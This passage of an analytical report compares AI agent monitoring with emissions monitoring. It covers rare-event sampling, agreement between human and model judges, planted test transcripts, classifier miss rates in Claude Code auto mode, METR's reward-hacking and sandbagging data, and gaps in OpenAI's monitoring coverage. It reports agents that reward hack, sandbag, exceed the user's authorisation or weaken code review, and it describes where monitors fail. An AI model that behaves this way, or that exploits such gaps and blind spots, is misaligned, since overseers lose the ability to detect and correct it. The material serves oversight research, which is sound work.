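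The misbehaviour that developers worry about most appears to be very rare, judging by their figures. Reading 3,000 transcripts would take experts 500 hours at ten minutes each. If they found no cases, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A company with 130,000 sessions a day could still have up to about 130 cases a day. OpenAI's internal monitor raised moderate alerts in roughly one session in 20,000, and if real cases were that rare, a sample of 3,000 would contain none 86% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 20,000, experts would have to read 60,000 transcripts without finding a case.

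Measuring sensitivity this way takes even more reading. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 real cases. To find that many, experts would have to read about 83,000 random transcripts if the true rate were 0.12%, and two million if it were 1 in 20,000.

These calculations assume that cases occur independently, which they often don't. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review in Transluce's data, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. A sample that left this user out would have given a much lower rate. A sample therefore needs to cover many users and projects, and its margin of error should allow for clusters of similar sessions.

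Experts can find more real cases in the same number of hours if they concentrate on transcripts with high suspicion scores. Many monitors produce such scores, so a developer can have experts read a larger share of the high-scoring transcripts and then weight the results to represent all traffic. Suppose a million transcripts contain 1,000 real cases, and 800 of these are among the 10,000 transcripts with the highest scores. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three cases. If experts instead read 1,500 high-scoring transcripts and 1,500 others, they would find about 120 cases in the first group and could estimate that all 10,000 high-scoring transcripts contain between about 660 and 940 cases.

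The other 1,500 would probably contain none of the 200 remaining cases, and finding none would be compatible with as many as nearly 2,000 such cases. If the experts did find one, its weight would add 660 cases to the estimate. Reading more of what the monitor scores as suspicious therefore gives a good count of the misbehaviour that the monitor at least partly recognises. It gives almost no information about how much misbehaviour the monitor scores as harmless, which a developer needs to know to calculate sensitivity.

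Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested such methods on ordinary classifiers. For a model that reads handwritten digits, they divided the data into groups and used scores to decide which examples to sample more heavily within each group. With 100 labelled examples, the mean squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a small breast cancer data set, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. The error rates in their six data sets ranged from 0.44% to 19%, so the gains may not carry over to events that occur once in 20,000 sessions.

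Other tools search for misbehaviour without trying to measure its rate. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares the actions of different groups of agents and picks out unusual actions for a person to read. On each of three test sets, it led to a confirmed problem within the first four actions. A developer can use such discoveries to improve the monitor's instructions or write new tests, but they can't replace a random sample, because the tool picks actions for being unusual.

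### How well experts and model judges agree

Expert reading can serve as a reference only if experts mostly agree. Percentage agreement can mislead when most transcripts contain no misbehavior. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, had three annotators label 200 runs by coding agents and compared the majority label with the verdicts of three model judges. On whether an agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotators 92.5% of the time. But if the annotators had found such a change in 15 of the 200 runs, a judge that never flagged anything would also have agreed with them 92.5% of the time.

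Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Three studies from 2026 report kappa both between people and between models and people. In *EUDAIMONIA*, six annotators judged whether 90 chatbot replies broke particular rules of conduct, with two annotators per reply. *Lies We Can See* covers deception by AI agents in 48 logs of simulated social situations. For *The Collaboration Tax*, four experts looked for several kinds of error, including made-up values, in transcripts of agents working together.

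| Study | What the labellers looked for | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Breaches of conduct rules | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Lies We Can See* | Deception | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Made-up values | 0.40 | 0.71 |

In the first two studies, the model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The last row compares the model with the majority vote of four experts, who often disagreed about what counted as made up. A majority vote evens out differences in how strict readers are, so it makes a better reference than any single reader. However, four experts would need a total of 2,000 hours to each read 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes per transcript.

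A model judge can agree well with humans overall but poorly on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three model judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Judgements of character seem harder still. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 300 samples of model behaviour and reports a correlation between human and model ratings of 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. A review of health-care research, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

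Long agent transcripts are particularly hard to judge. The two better judges in Do and colleagues' study did worst on whether the agent had met the task's requirements overall (72% and 68.5% agreement), because they had to follow every action through a long log. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a finding by Mohammadi that judges caught only 45% of the defects in a transcript when the agent's final answer was correct. This is worrying for behaviour monitoring, because an agent may well break a rule while completing its task. The same paper describes a judge that agreed with itself 98% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56% of the time, so a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate.

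Most of this research concerns behaviour that is common enough to study in a few hundred examples. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at real conversations in which people may hand too much of their judgement to Claude, Anthropic's model. One person rated 50 of the conversations on seven scales with four levels each. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers could do only limited checks on their classifiers for actual loss of judgement, because such cases were so rare.

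Experts may agree on a judgment without having enough evidence to get it right. The blog post *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer in a transcript could be deception or just a mistake. Transluce's researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. They also found omissions harder to detect than actions, since someone has to check the entire transcript to confirm that an agent never did something.

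### Planted test transcripts

Planted transcripts solve the shortage of real cases. The tester knows which transcripts contain misbehaviour, so 100 with misbehaviour give an estimate of sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, and 400 to within about five. The test set can contain a much larger share of misbehaviour than real traffic, because the correction formula uses only the sensitivity and specificity from the test. But both must be the same in the test as in real use, and critics of planted transcripts doubt that they are.

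Results for one Anthropic product show how much the choice of test cases can matter. In "auto mode", a classifier checks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code and blocks dangerous ones before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives miss rates of 5.7% for 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% for 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The gap is too large to be chance, although with only 52 real cases the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Some of the gap may arise because the two sets contain different kinds of dangerous action. The real set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

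*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate using 128 prompts that were deliberately unclear about how much the user had authorised. The system missed 81% of the 142 actions it should have blocked. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, which missed 70% of the ones that did. The prompts were meant to be hard, and another Claude model made the initial judgements about which actions were dangerous, with human checks. So 81% is no better an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use than 5.7%. Measured sensitivity depends on the test cases as much as on the monitor, so a developer who publishes a sensitivity figure should say where the cases came from.

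In *MALT* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to build a reference set that outsiders could use. It collected 10,919 agent transcripts, and its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. The set includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking. Most examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, came from a model that METR had instructed to behave that way. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

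A company with 130,000 sessions a day could not use that setting, because it would have to review 6,500 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would catch fewer cases. METR also warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, that it found no severe natural case of sandbagging, and that strong results on the set are not sufficient evidence that a monitor can detect real-world risks. In METR's own evaluations, its monitors missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that staff found by other methods.

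The objection that planted transcripts are unrealistic is most convincing for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI could hardly have planted examples of its long-running model's failures before seeing them in internal use. The objection is weaker where recorded incidents exist, because testers can model new cases on them. Planted cases are also not always too easy. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic says readers should not take the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

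Planted transcripts are therefore more useful for showing that a monitor is bad than for showing that it is good. Missing a third of them reveals a real weakness, but catching them all shows only that the monitor can catch cases like those. The test is more informative if someone other than the developer writes the cases and withholds some of them. Apollo did this, and on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not merely fitted the classifier to the examples it had seen.

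The nearest equivalent to a planted transcript in pollution control is calibration gas. An outside supplier certifies the gas, but AI developers mostly vouch for their own test cases. An outside assessor could at least mix planted transcripts with real ones and ask experts to tell them apart. If the experts can do this easily, the monitor, which is itself a model, may be able to as well.

### Second monitors and reports from people

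A second monitor built by someone else can check far more traffic than human experts can. Transcripts on which the two monitors disagree are good ones for humans to review, because they may reveal weaknesses in either monitor. But when neither monitor flags a transcript, it may be harmless, or both monitors may miss the same kind of problem.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example of how agreement between monitors can mislead. The original judge had penalised agents for false statements even when they were only reporting what a teammate had said. Three new model judges assessed 10,992 items and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76 on whether an agent had itself asserted something. Under the original definition, their answers largely matched the original judge's verdicts. A second monitor with the same flawed definition would therefore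 have appeared to confirm the first. Whoever builds a second monitor should write its instructions independently, and preferably use a model from another company.

Reports from users and staff don't depend on a model's judgement, and they can reveal new kinds of problem, as in the method Sheahan described. But they over-represent obvious cases, which was the weakness of OpenAI's comparison with its employees' reports.

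Anthropic's tests of auto mode give an estimate of this bias. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 that testers refused, or 96%. Someone who knew only about the commands that testers refused would thus have estimated a miss rate of 4% instead of 11%. The error would probably be larger for subtle misbehaviour, since every command in this test was clearly dangerous.

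The same figures can test a method ecologists use to count animals. If two observers find cases independently, the total number of cases is roughly the first observer's count times the second's, divided by the number that both found. Here that gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, which is 7% below the real total of 1,053. The method works passably in this example, but any two checks, including two monitors, will underestimate the total if they both miss the same difficult cases.

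### Measuring the whole chain

A monitor's flag does nothing unless someone acts on it, so the correction formula has to use the sensitivity of the whole process. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food and drink ordering system with a built-in model judge. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the system's automatic quality gate failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks and never used the judge's assessments. The correction formula can't help here, because if the gate flags nothing and raises no false alarms, the formula gives a true rate of zero whatever the sensitivity.

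Later filters can also remove correct flags. Auto mode has a fast first stage that missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines those flags, cut false alarms to 0.4%, making the product usable, but raised the miss rate to 17%. A company that published only the first stage's result would overstate the system's catch rate as 93% when it is 83%.

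Human review can miss more real cases than any automatic filter. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were approving routine steps in a test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its classifier did better. Trained reviewers who know that a monitor has flagged a transcript should do much better, but they too spend most of their time on false alarms, and only testing these reviewers can show how many real cases they dismiss.

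GovAI wants companies to publish figures on human review. To get realistic figures, a developer has to mix the planted transcripts into ordinary traffic without telling reviewers which ones they are or when they will arrive. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of the planted transcripts so that the company can later exclude them from its published totals.

Suppose a developer plants 200 transcripts and reviewers confirm 76 of them as serious. The whole process then has a sensitivity of 38%, with a 95% range of about 31% to 45%. If reviewers also confirmed 100 real cases over the same period, the actual total was probably between about 220 and 320, provided the real cases were no harder to catch than the planted ones.

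## Missing readings: substitution rules for smokestacks and unmonitored AI traffic

Audits and planted transcripts test a monitor's readings, but sometimes a monitor takes none because it has broken down, needs maintenance or has failed a test. If a power station could leave the missing hours out of its total, they would count as zero emissions, and the operator would save allowances by switching the monitor off. The US rule prevents this by requiring substitute data, with higher values for longer or more frequent gaps.

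### The ladder for sulphur dioxide

Section 75.33 of the federal monitoring rule sets the values for sulphur dioxide. Its text appears in eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. The value depends on how long the outage lasts and on the monitor's availability, which is its recent record of producing valid readings:

availability = valid hours in the last 8,760 operating hours / 8,760 × 100%

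There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the formula covers the past twelve months for a plant that runs continuously. For a plant that runs less often, it covers a longer period, up to three years.

| Availability | Length of outage | Concentration the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
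| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The maximum potential concentration is roughly the highest that the plant's fuel could produce. It doesn't depend on recent readings, so an operator can't lower it by running cleanly for a month.

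Short outages of a reliable monitor don't penalize the plant, since the average of the hours on either side is a fair guess at the missing readings. But a period with many missing hours affects the plant for a long time, because each one stays in the availability figure for another 8,760 hours of operation. The plant also recalculates its availability every hour during an outage. If the figure starts at 95.1%, it drops below 95% after about nine hours, and the remaining hours fall under the stricter rule.

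An operator can avoid substitution by using a certified backup monitor. Plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the gas, can report lower values on the bottom two rungs if they can show that the scrubber was working properly during the outage. Below 80%, such a plant may report the greater of 1.25 times its highest recent reading with the scrubber on and the highest concentration it would expect with the scrubber on. Other evidence about a gap can therefore justify a milder assumption.

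### One outage at four levels of availability

The plant from the earlier examples releases about one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour at a concentration of 200 ppm. Suppose its sulphur dioxide monitor fails for 30 hours while its flow monitor keeps working. In the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile concentration was 260 ppm, the 95th percentile was 290 ppm and the maximum was 350 ppm. The maximum potential concentration is 800 ppm. If the plant emits at 200 ppm throughout the outage, it releases about 30 tons.

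| Availability | Reported concentration | Reported emissions | Tons reported but not emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 260 ppm | 39 tons | 9 |
| 92% | 290 ppm | 43 tons | 13 |
| 85% | 350 ppm | 52 tons | 22 |
| 78% | 800 ppm | 120 tons | 90 |

The outage lowers availability by only about a third of a percentage point, so the plant stays in the same availability bracket throughout. The plant at 78% could report as little as 437.5 ppm, or about 65 tons, if it had a scrubber and could show that the scrubber was working.

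The higher value applies to the whole outage, including its early hours. At 96% availability, a 24-hour outage would add about 24 tons to the plant's total, which matches what the plant emitted during that time. A 25-hour outage would add about 32 tons. The extra hour uses up more than eight allowances, so a technician has a strong reason to finish the repair within a day.

The same leniency towards short outages leaves room for abuse. Suppose the operator burns high-sulphur coal for 20 hours while the monitor is off, then returns to the usual coal before switching it back on. The hours on either side would be normal, so the plant would report 200 ppm for gas that might have been at 600. A plant can lose up to 438 of 8,760 hours of readings and stay at 95%. If it used them all this way, it would hide about 870 tons, or 9% of its emissions. The substitution formula alone would not prevent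 this, but the pattern would leave traces in fuel records and in the plant's hourly reports, which show how each value was obtained.

### What a gap costs, and how many there are

Each reported ton uses up an allowance, so missing readings cost operators money. Whatever the reason for a gap, operators can reduce that cost only by producing better evidence, for example by repairing the monitor or installing a backup.

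The cost depends on the price of an allowance. In the programme's first decade, allowances often sold for $100 to $200. At $150, the 90 extra tons in the example would cost $13,500.

EPA (2021) counted how often plants used substitute data from 2015 to 2019. The count covered 3,963 generating units and 181.2 million operating hours across five kinds of measurement. Plants had valid measurements for 99.4% of these hours. For sulphur dioxide, they substituted 0.9% of hours, and for gas flow 1.1%. EPA also sorted the 1.1 million substituted hours by how likely the substitute value was to exceed real emissions:

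| Likelihood of overestimation | Hours | Share of substituted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 388,837 | 35% |
| Moderate | 246,793 | 22% |
| High | 468,781 | 42% |

So when plants had gaps in their readings, the harshest substitution rules applied fairly often. For sulphur dioxide alone, however, values highly likely to be overestimates were used in at most 0.2% of all hours.

EPA (2021) separately analysed availability and found a median of 99.8% for sulphur dioxide monitors at the end of 2020. A monitor at that level would have to miss about 420 more hours before it fell below 95%. A typical plant is therefore far from triggering the rules for availability below 95%, and the 24-hour limit matters more in practice. The charts leave out a small number of outliers, which could include the monitors with the most gaps.

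With so few gaps, missing data can't distort the national total much. Even if plants had emitted sulphur dioxide at three times their normal rate during every hour with substituted data, and had reported only the normal rate, their reports would have missed less than 2% of emissions. This limit applies only to missing readings. An hour counts as measured if the monitor is recorded as passing its tests, even if the results were falsified.

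Operators probably had little financial incentive to avoid gaps in the years that EPA counted. Sulphur dioxide allowances had become so plentiful that they sold for less than a dollar in EPA's yearly auctions. Ninety extra tons would have cost an operator less than $90, barely enough to pay a technician for an hour.

Nitrogen oxide allowances were worth far more than sulphur dioxide allowances, but the statistics don't show that plants maintained their nitrogen oxide monitors better. Plants substituted data for a smaller share of hours for nitrogen oxide concentration (0.4%) than for sulphur dioxide, but the systems that measure the nitrogen oxide emission rate had a slightly lower median availability, at 99.6%. Those systems need two working instruments, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The law also requires operators to keep monitors running, and by then they had two decades of experience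 and settled maintenance routines.

### Public air monitors, where gaps are free

State and local agencies run most of the outdoor monitors that the US uses to judge whether an area meets federal air-quality limits. An area that exceeds the limits may face stricter permits for industry, so local officials can have a reason to prefer low readings. If a monitor takes no reading on a polluted day, the day drops out of the average instead of being assigned a high value, provided that enough valid days remain.

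Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether agencies take advantage of this. Nobody knows what a monitor would have recorded while it was off, so the researchers used air-quality alerts, which are public warnings that local governments issue when they forecast high pollution, whether or not the monitor is running that day. If outages were accidental, they should be about as common on alert days as on other days.

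They first examined a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that had come under suspicion because it stopped sampling during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then applied the test to more than 1,300 monitors across the country. Even if no monitor had been manipulated, about 65 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed a similar pattern.

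Where gaps carry no penalty, some monitors seem to stop when their readings would be unwelcome, but readings are almost complete where a gap raises the reported figure. This fits the theory behind substitution rules but doesn't prove that the rules work, because power stations and public agencies also differ in equipment, budgets and legal duties, any of which could affect the number of gaps. Some outages on alert days may also have innocent causes, since heat and smoke can disable instruments. Mu, Rubin and Zou studied when readings were missing, but EPA's count covers only how many hours were missing, so a plant with 99% availability could still have its gaps at convenient times.

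A better test would use the thresholds in the rule. If the cost of substitute data affects operators' behaviour, reliable monitors should come back into service just before the 24-hour limit more often than just after it. The effect should also be stronger in years when allowances were expensive. EPA publishes the hourly data this test needs.

### What AI monitoring leaves out

Gas that leaves a smokestack while the monitor is off can't be measured later, but an AI developer can fill some gaps in its monitoring by reading stored transcripts, even weeks afterward. Anthropic did this when it found that its pipeline for contractors' feedback had lacked working safeguards. A developer can't fill a gap this way if nobody kept the transcripts or if someone else holds them.

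One such gap comes from zero data retention, under which developers keep no transcripts for some business customers. OpenAI offered this to eligible customers for its most capable models in August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*, 2026). Existing automatic checks still assess this traffic, but they assess each exchange separately, according to a Chinese trade report (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). OpenAI was testing an addition called Private Safety Processing, which links related exchanges and returns a narrow signal about the type of activity without letting staff see the text.

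This is a sensible way to look for customers who probe a model's safeguards or coordinate several accounts. It is not designed to catch an agent that misleads an honest customer, and a reviewer could not tell from the signal alone whether an accusation was true. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, thought the design was feasible but hard to verify.

Customers can also reach a model through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. The transcripts may then be stored in the customer's part of that cloud, outside the developer's systems. Downloaded models leave an even larger gap because they run on the user's computers. The developer receives no transcripts and usually doesn't know how many sessions there are.

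Some activity inside the company can also go unmonitored. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is scored on each attempt. An agent in training may run commands much as it would in ordinary use. Staff also build their own tools and run agents on local machines, and these may not send transcripts to the monitor, as OpenAI acknowledged in March.

### Three coverage figures for one company

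Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated OpenAI's coverage in the summer of 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week exercise, which began on July 21. The evaluators had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. Their two estimates look much worse than the figure OpenAI published in March, but all three numbers measure different things. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the details.

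| Figure | Who gave it | Traffic counted | What the percentage means | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | OpenAI | Internal coding traffic | Monitored | March 2026 |
| 99.2% | METR | Internal agents that use Codex | Eligible for monitoring | Up to July 21, 2026 |
| 75% to 94% | METR | Internal agents that reach models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API | Eligible for monitoring | Up to July 21, 2026 |

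The Responses API lets software send requests to OpenAI's models. It carries many kinds of agent work besides coding with Codex, so lower coverage there doesn't contradict the figure from March. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring at the time, and new models and tools had come into use since the spring. The two figures for coding are closer, but if both were exact and counted the same traffic, the uncovered share would have grown eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

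"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Errors or heavy load could still prevent some of it from being monitored, although METR saw information suggesting that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests. METR also estimated that on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unmonitored between May and July because of a problem that OpenAI's staff had identified and fixed during the exercise. Actual coverage of Codex traffic in those months would then have been closer to 89% than 99.2%. The 10% estimate is uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a better one.

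METR's estimates exclude agents that ran on an internal research service, because METR couldn't determine how much traffic the service carried. The monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, as Constantin also reported, though METR learned that OpenAI had monitored a subset of training sessions between March and June.

OpenAI told METR that it had since significantly changed the system's intended coverage, but METR had not evaluated that claim. In its October account of the monitoring system, OpenAI reported that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The summer's figures are therefore out of date for OpenAI, but they still show how hard coverage is to measure. Two specialists with deep access could estimate only that 6% to 25% of an important class of traffic was ineligible, and they warned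 that the true share could lie outside that range.

A power station doesn't have this problem because its electricity output shows how many hours it ran. An AI developer needs a similar count that doesn't come from the monitoring system. It could record how much text its models generate on all its servers and compare that with how much the monitors read. A tool that nobody had connected to the monitor would show up as a difference between the two totals, even if the monitoring team didn't know the tool existed.

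### Filling the gap with a number

Suppose a company's systems run 10 million sessions in three months and its monitoring covers 85% of them. After correcting for cases the monitor missed, the company estimates that the 8.5 million monitored sessions contained 425 cases of misbehaviour, or one per 20,000 sessions. It has no readings for the other 1.5 million.

The mildest assumption is that the unmonitored sessions are like the rest, which adds 75 cases for a total of 500. This assumption is reasonable when the monitor fails at random, for example because a server crashes. It corresponds to averaging the hours before and after a short outage.

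When the gaps in monitoring have something in common, the company could fill them in with a high rate, such as the worst rate among the types of deployment it does monitor. If that is one session in 4,000, the rate of misbehavior for agents with broad access to internal servers, the gap adds 375 cases and brings the total to 800. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to prefer the worst rate to the average, because the gap there was in tests of hacking skills, where trouble is more likely than usual.

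The worst case is harder to define for AI traffic. The sulphur in a plant's fuel limits how much sulphur dioxide can leave the stack, but nothing comparable limits how often an AI system misbehaves. Counting every unmonitored session as a case would give an uninformative ceiling of 1.5 million. Tests in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour might give a more useful one. If the system misbehaves in 2% of those tests, the gap would count as 30,000 cases.

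| Rate assumed for unmonitored sessions | Total at 85% coverage | Total at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average: 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 500 |
| High: 1 in 4,000 | 800 | 520 |
| Worst case: 1 in 50 | 30,425 | 2,495 |

If missing readings are filled in with the average rate, better coverage makes no difference to the reported total, so the company gains nothing by improving it. If they are filled in with the worst-case rate, raising coverage from 85% to 99% cuts the total by more than 90%. A rate that is too high to be an accurate estimate may therefore still be useful, because it gives the company a reason to improve coverage.

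The company could also reduce the number by collecting evidence. Suppose it gets permission to have experts read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions from the gap, and they find no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate in the gap is probably below one in 1,000, so the company could replace 30,000 assumed cases with 1,500. Plants with scrubbers get a similar reduction when they prove the scrubber was working.

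Such a rule would need to define a valid reading. Otherwise a company could run a very cheap monitor on the remaining 15% of its traffic, find nothing and report 100% coverage. Sulphur dioxide readings become invalid when a monitor fails its audit. Similarly, an AI session could count as monitored only if the monitor catches a minimum share of planted transcripts of the same kind. A ladder could then depend on the share of traffic covered by monitors that pass and how long a gap has lasted, both of which a company can control.

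### Making a gap costly when incidents have no price

A power station pays for each ton it reports. An AI developer that reports 30,425 incidents instead of 500 may be embarrassed, but it owes nothing. It could also explain that nearly all of the incidents are assumed, and most readers would reasonably ignore them. Substitution would have little effect on AI developers unless the substituted number had consequences.

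One option is to set a limit on the incident rate and count assumed cases towards it. Suppose a regulator, or the company's own safety policy, requires the company to restrict a system if misbehaviour exceeds one session in 10,000. With 10 million sessions, the limit is 1,000 cases. The company in the example has 425 in its monitored traffic, which leaves room for 575 in the gap. The worst-case assumption would put it far over the limit. To bring the count under the limit by sampling, experts would have to read about 7,800 unmonitored sessions without finding a case, which would take roughly 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. If misbehaviour were just as common in the gap as in the monitored traffic, they would find at least one case about a third of the time and have to read more. The company would have to compare the cost of this reading with the cost of connecting the missing traffic to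 a monitor.

This penalizes gaps in monitoring without charging for incidents, but its effect depends on the limit and on what counts as a case. Incidents are much easier to reclassify than tons of sulphur dioxide, so a company could stay under the limit by grading them leniently.

A simpler option is to restrict unmonitored use directly, without estimating incidents. Agents could lose some permissions whenever monitoring coverage of their type of work fell below a set level. For instance, they might keep full access at 95% coverage or above. Below that they might lose access to the open internet, then to the code that trains new models, and below 80% staff might have to stop using them for that work. These thresholds come from the smokestack rule and would need their own justification. More importantly, the consequence would be automatic, as it is for power stations, so nobody would have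 to show that an agent had done anything wrong during the gap. A company could arrange this fairly easily because it controls the agents, their permissions and the monitor.

Anthropic has tried a restriction of this kind on its customers. Under a policy that took effect on June 9, 2026, described in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, organisations with zero data retention could use the company's most capable models only if they let Anthropic or their cloud provider keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. They could still use other models without retention. Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. The policy did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data for safety purposes.

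The policy made customers choose between privacy and access to the best models, but it didn't last long in its original form. In September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described a plan for automated monitoring on customers' own clouds. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. OpenAI had meanwhile offered zero data retention on its own top models, so customers who disliked Anthropic's terms could switch. It is unclear whether this influenced Anthropic, but a company risks losing business if it restricts unmonitored use and a competitor doesn't. Power stations can't escape substitute data in this way, because the rule applies to all of their competitors too.

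The customers' objections also deserve weight. A hospital or law firm may have a duty to keep its records from outsiders, and a large store of transcripts is an attractive target for thieves. Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion by letting staff see only conversations that had been flagged for serious harm or that a customer asked them to review, and by logging all access. Monitoring on the customer's own servers could in principle keep the records confidential and still produce the readings. The customer would keep the transcripts, run an approved monitor on them and send the developer only the number of sessions, the number of flags and the results on planted transcripts. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have described look for misuse by people, but a similar arrangement could count misbehaviour by the AI. Someone would still need to check that customers ran the monitor on everything,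 since they would be reporting on themselves.

None of these measures works for downloaded models. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), the developer can't withdraw permissions, require retention or sample the traffic. A substitution rule would assign the developer a large assumed number of incidents that it had no way to reduce. Any restriction has to come before release, when the developer can still test how the model behaves without supervision and decide whether to publish it.

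## False records: how they were made and what exposed them

The rules on substitute data apply only to hours for which a plant reports that it has no valid reading. If a plant falsifies its readings instead, the rules don't apply and its reports look like accurate ones. A power station in Massachusetts and a water company in England both misled their regulators for years despite being subject to detailed monitoring rules.

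### Berkshire Power

Berkshire Power was a gas-fired station in Agawam, Massachusetts. Power Plant Management Services managed it for the owner, and a third company, Wood Group, supplied the staff who ran it. According to the charging document, *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2016), the management company's general manager at the plant had staff bias the emissions monitors from about January 2009 to March 2011. Fred Baker, Wood Group's operations and maintenance manager, passed on the orders, and a technician, Scott Paterson, adjusted the monitors so that they showed nitrogen oxides about 0.5 parts per million (ppm) too low and oxygen about 0.5 percentage points too low.

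Oxygen isn't a pollutant, but it affects the reported figure. Extra air dilutes the exhaust, so the calculation uses the oxygen reading to undo the dilution:

corrected concentration = measured concentration × constant / (20.9 − oxygen percentage)

The divisor is 20.9, the percentage of oxygen in ordinary air, minus the oxygen reading. If the exhaust contains 15% oxygen but the monitor shows 14.5%, the divisor rises from 5.9 to 6.4 and the result falls by about 8%. Subtracting 0.5 ppm from a true concentration of, say, 4 ppm lowers the result by another 12.5%. Together, these two small errors would understate emissions by almost a fifth.

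The motive was money. The plant's pollution controls were failing, and one of the catalysts that clean the exhaust had come loose from its mounting. The plant would have had to shut down to fix it, or generate less electricity to stay within its pollution limits without a repair. Until June 2010, a contract with the regional grid operator also paid the plant up to $26 million a year, or about $2,740 an hour, just for being available. The general manager therefore had staff tell the grid operator that the plant was available when it was under repair.

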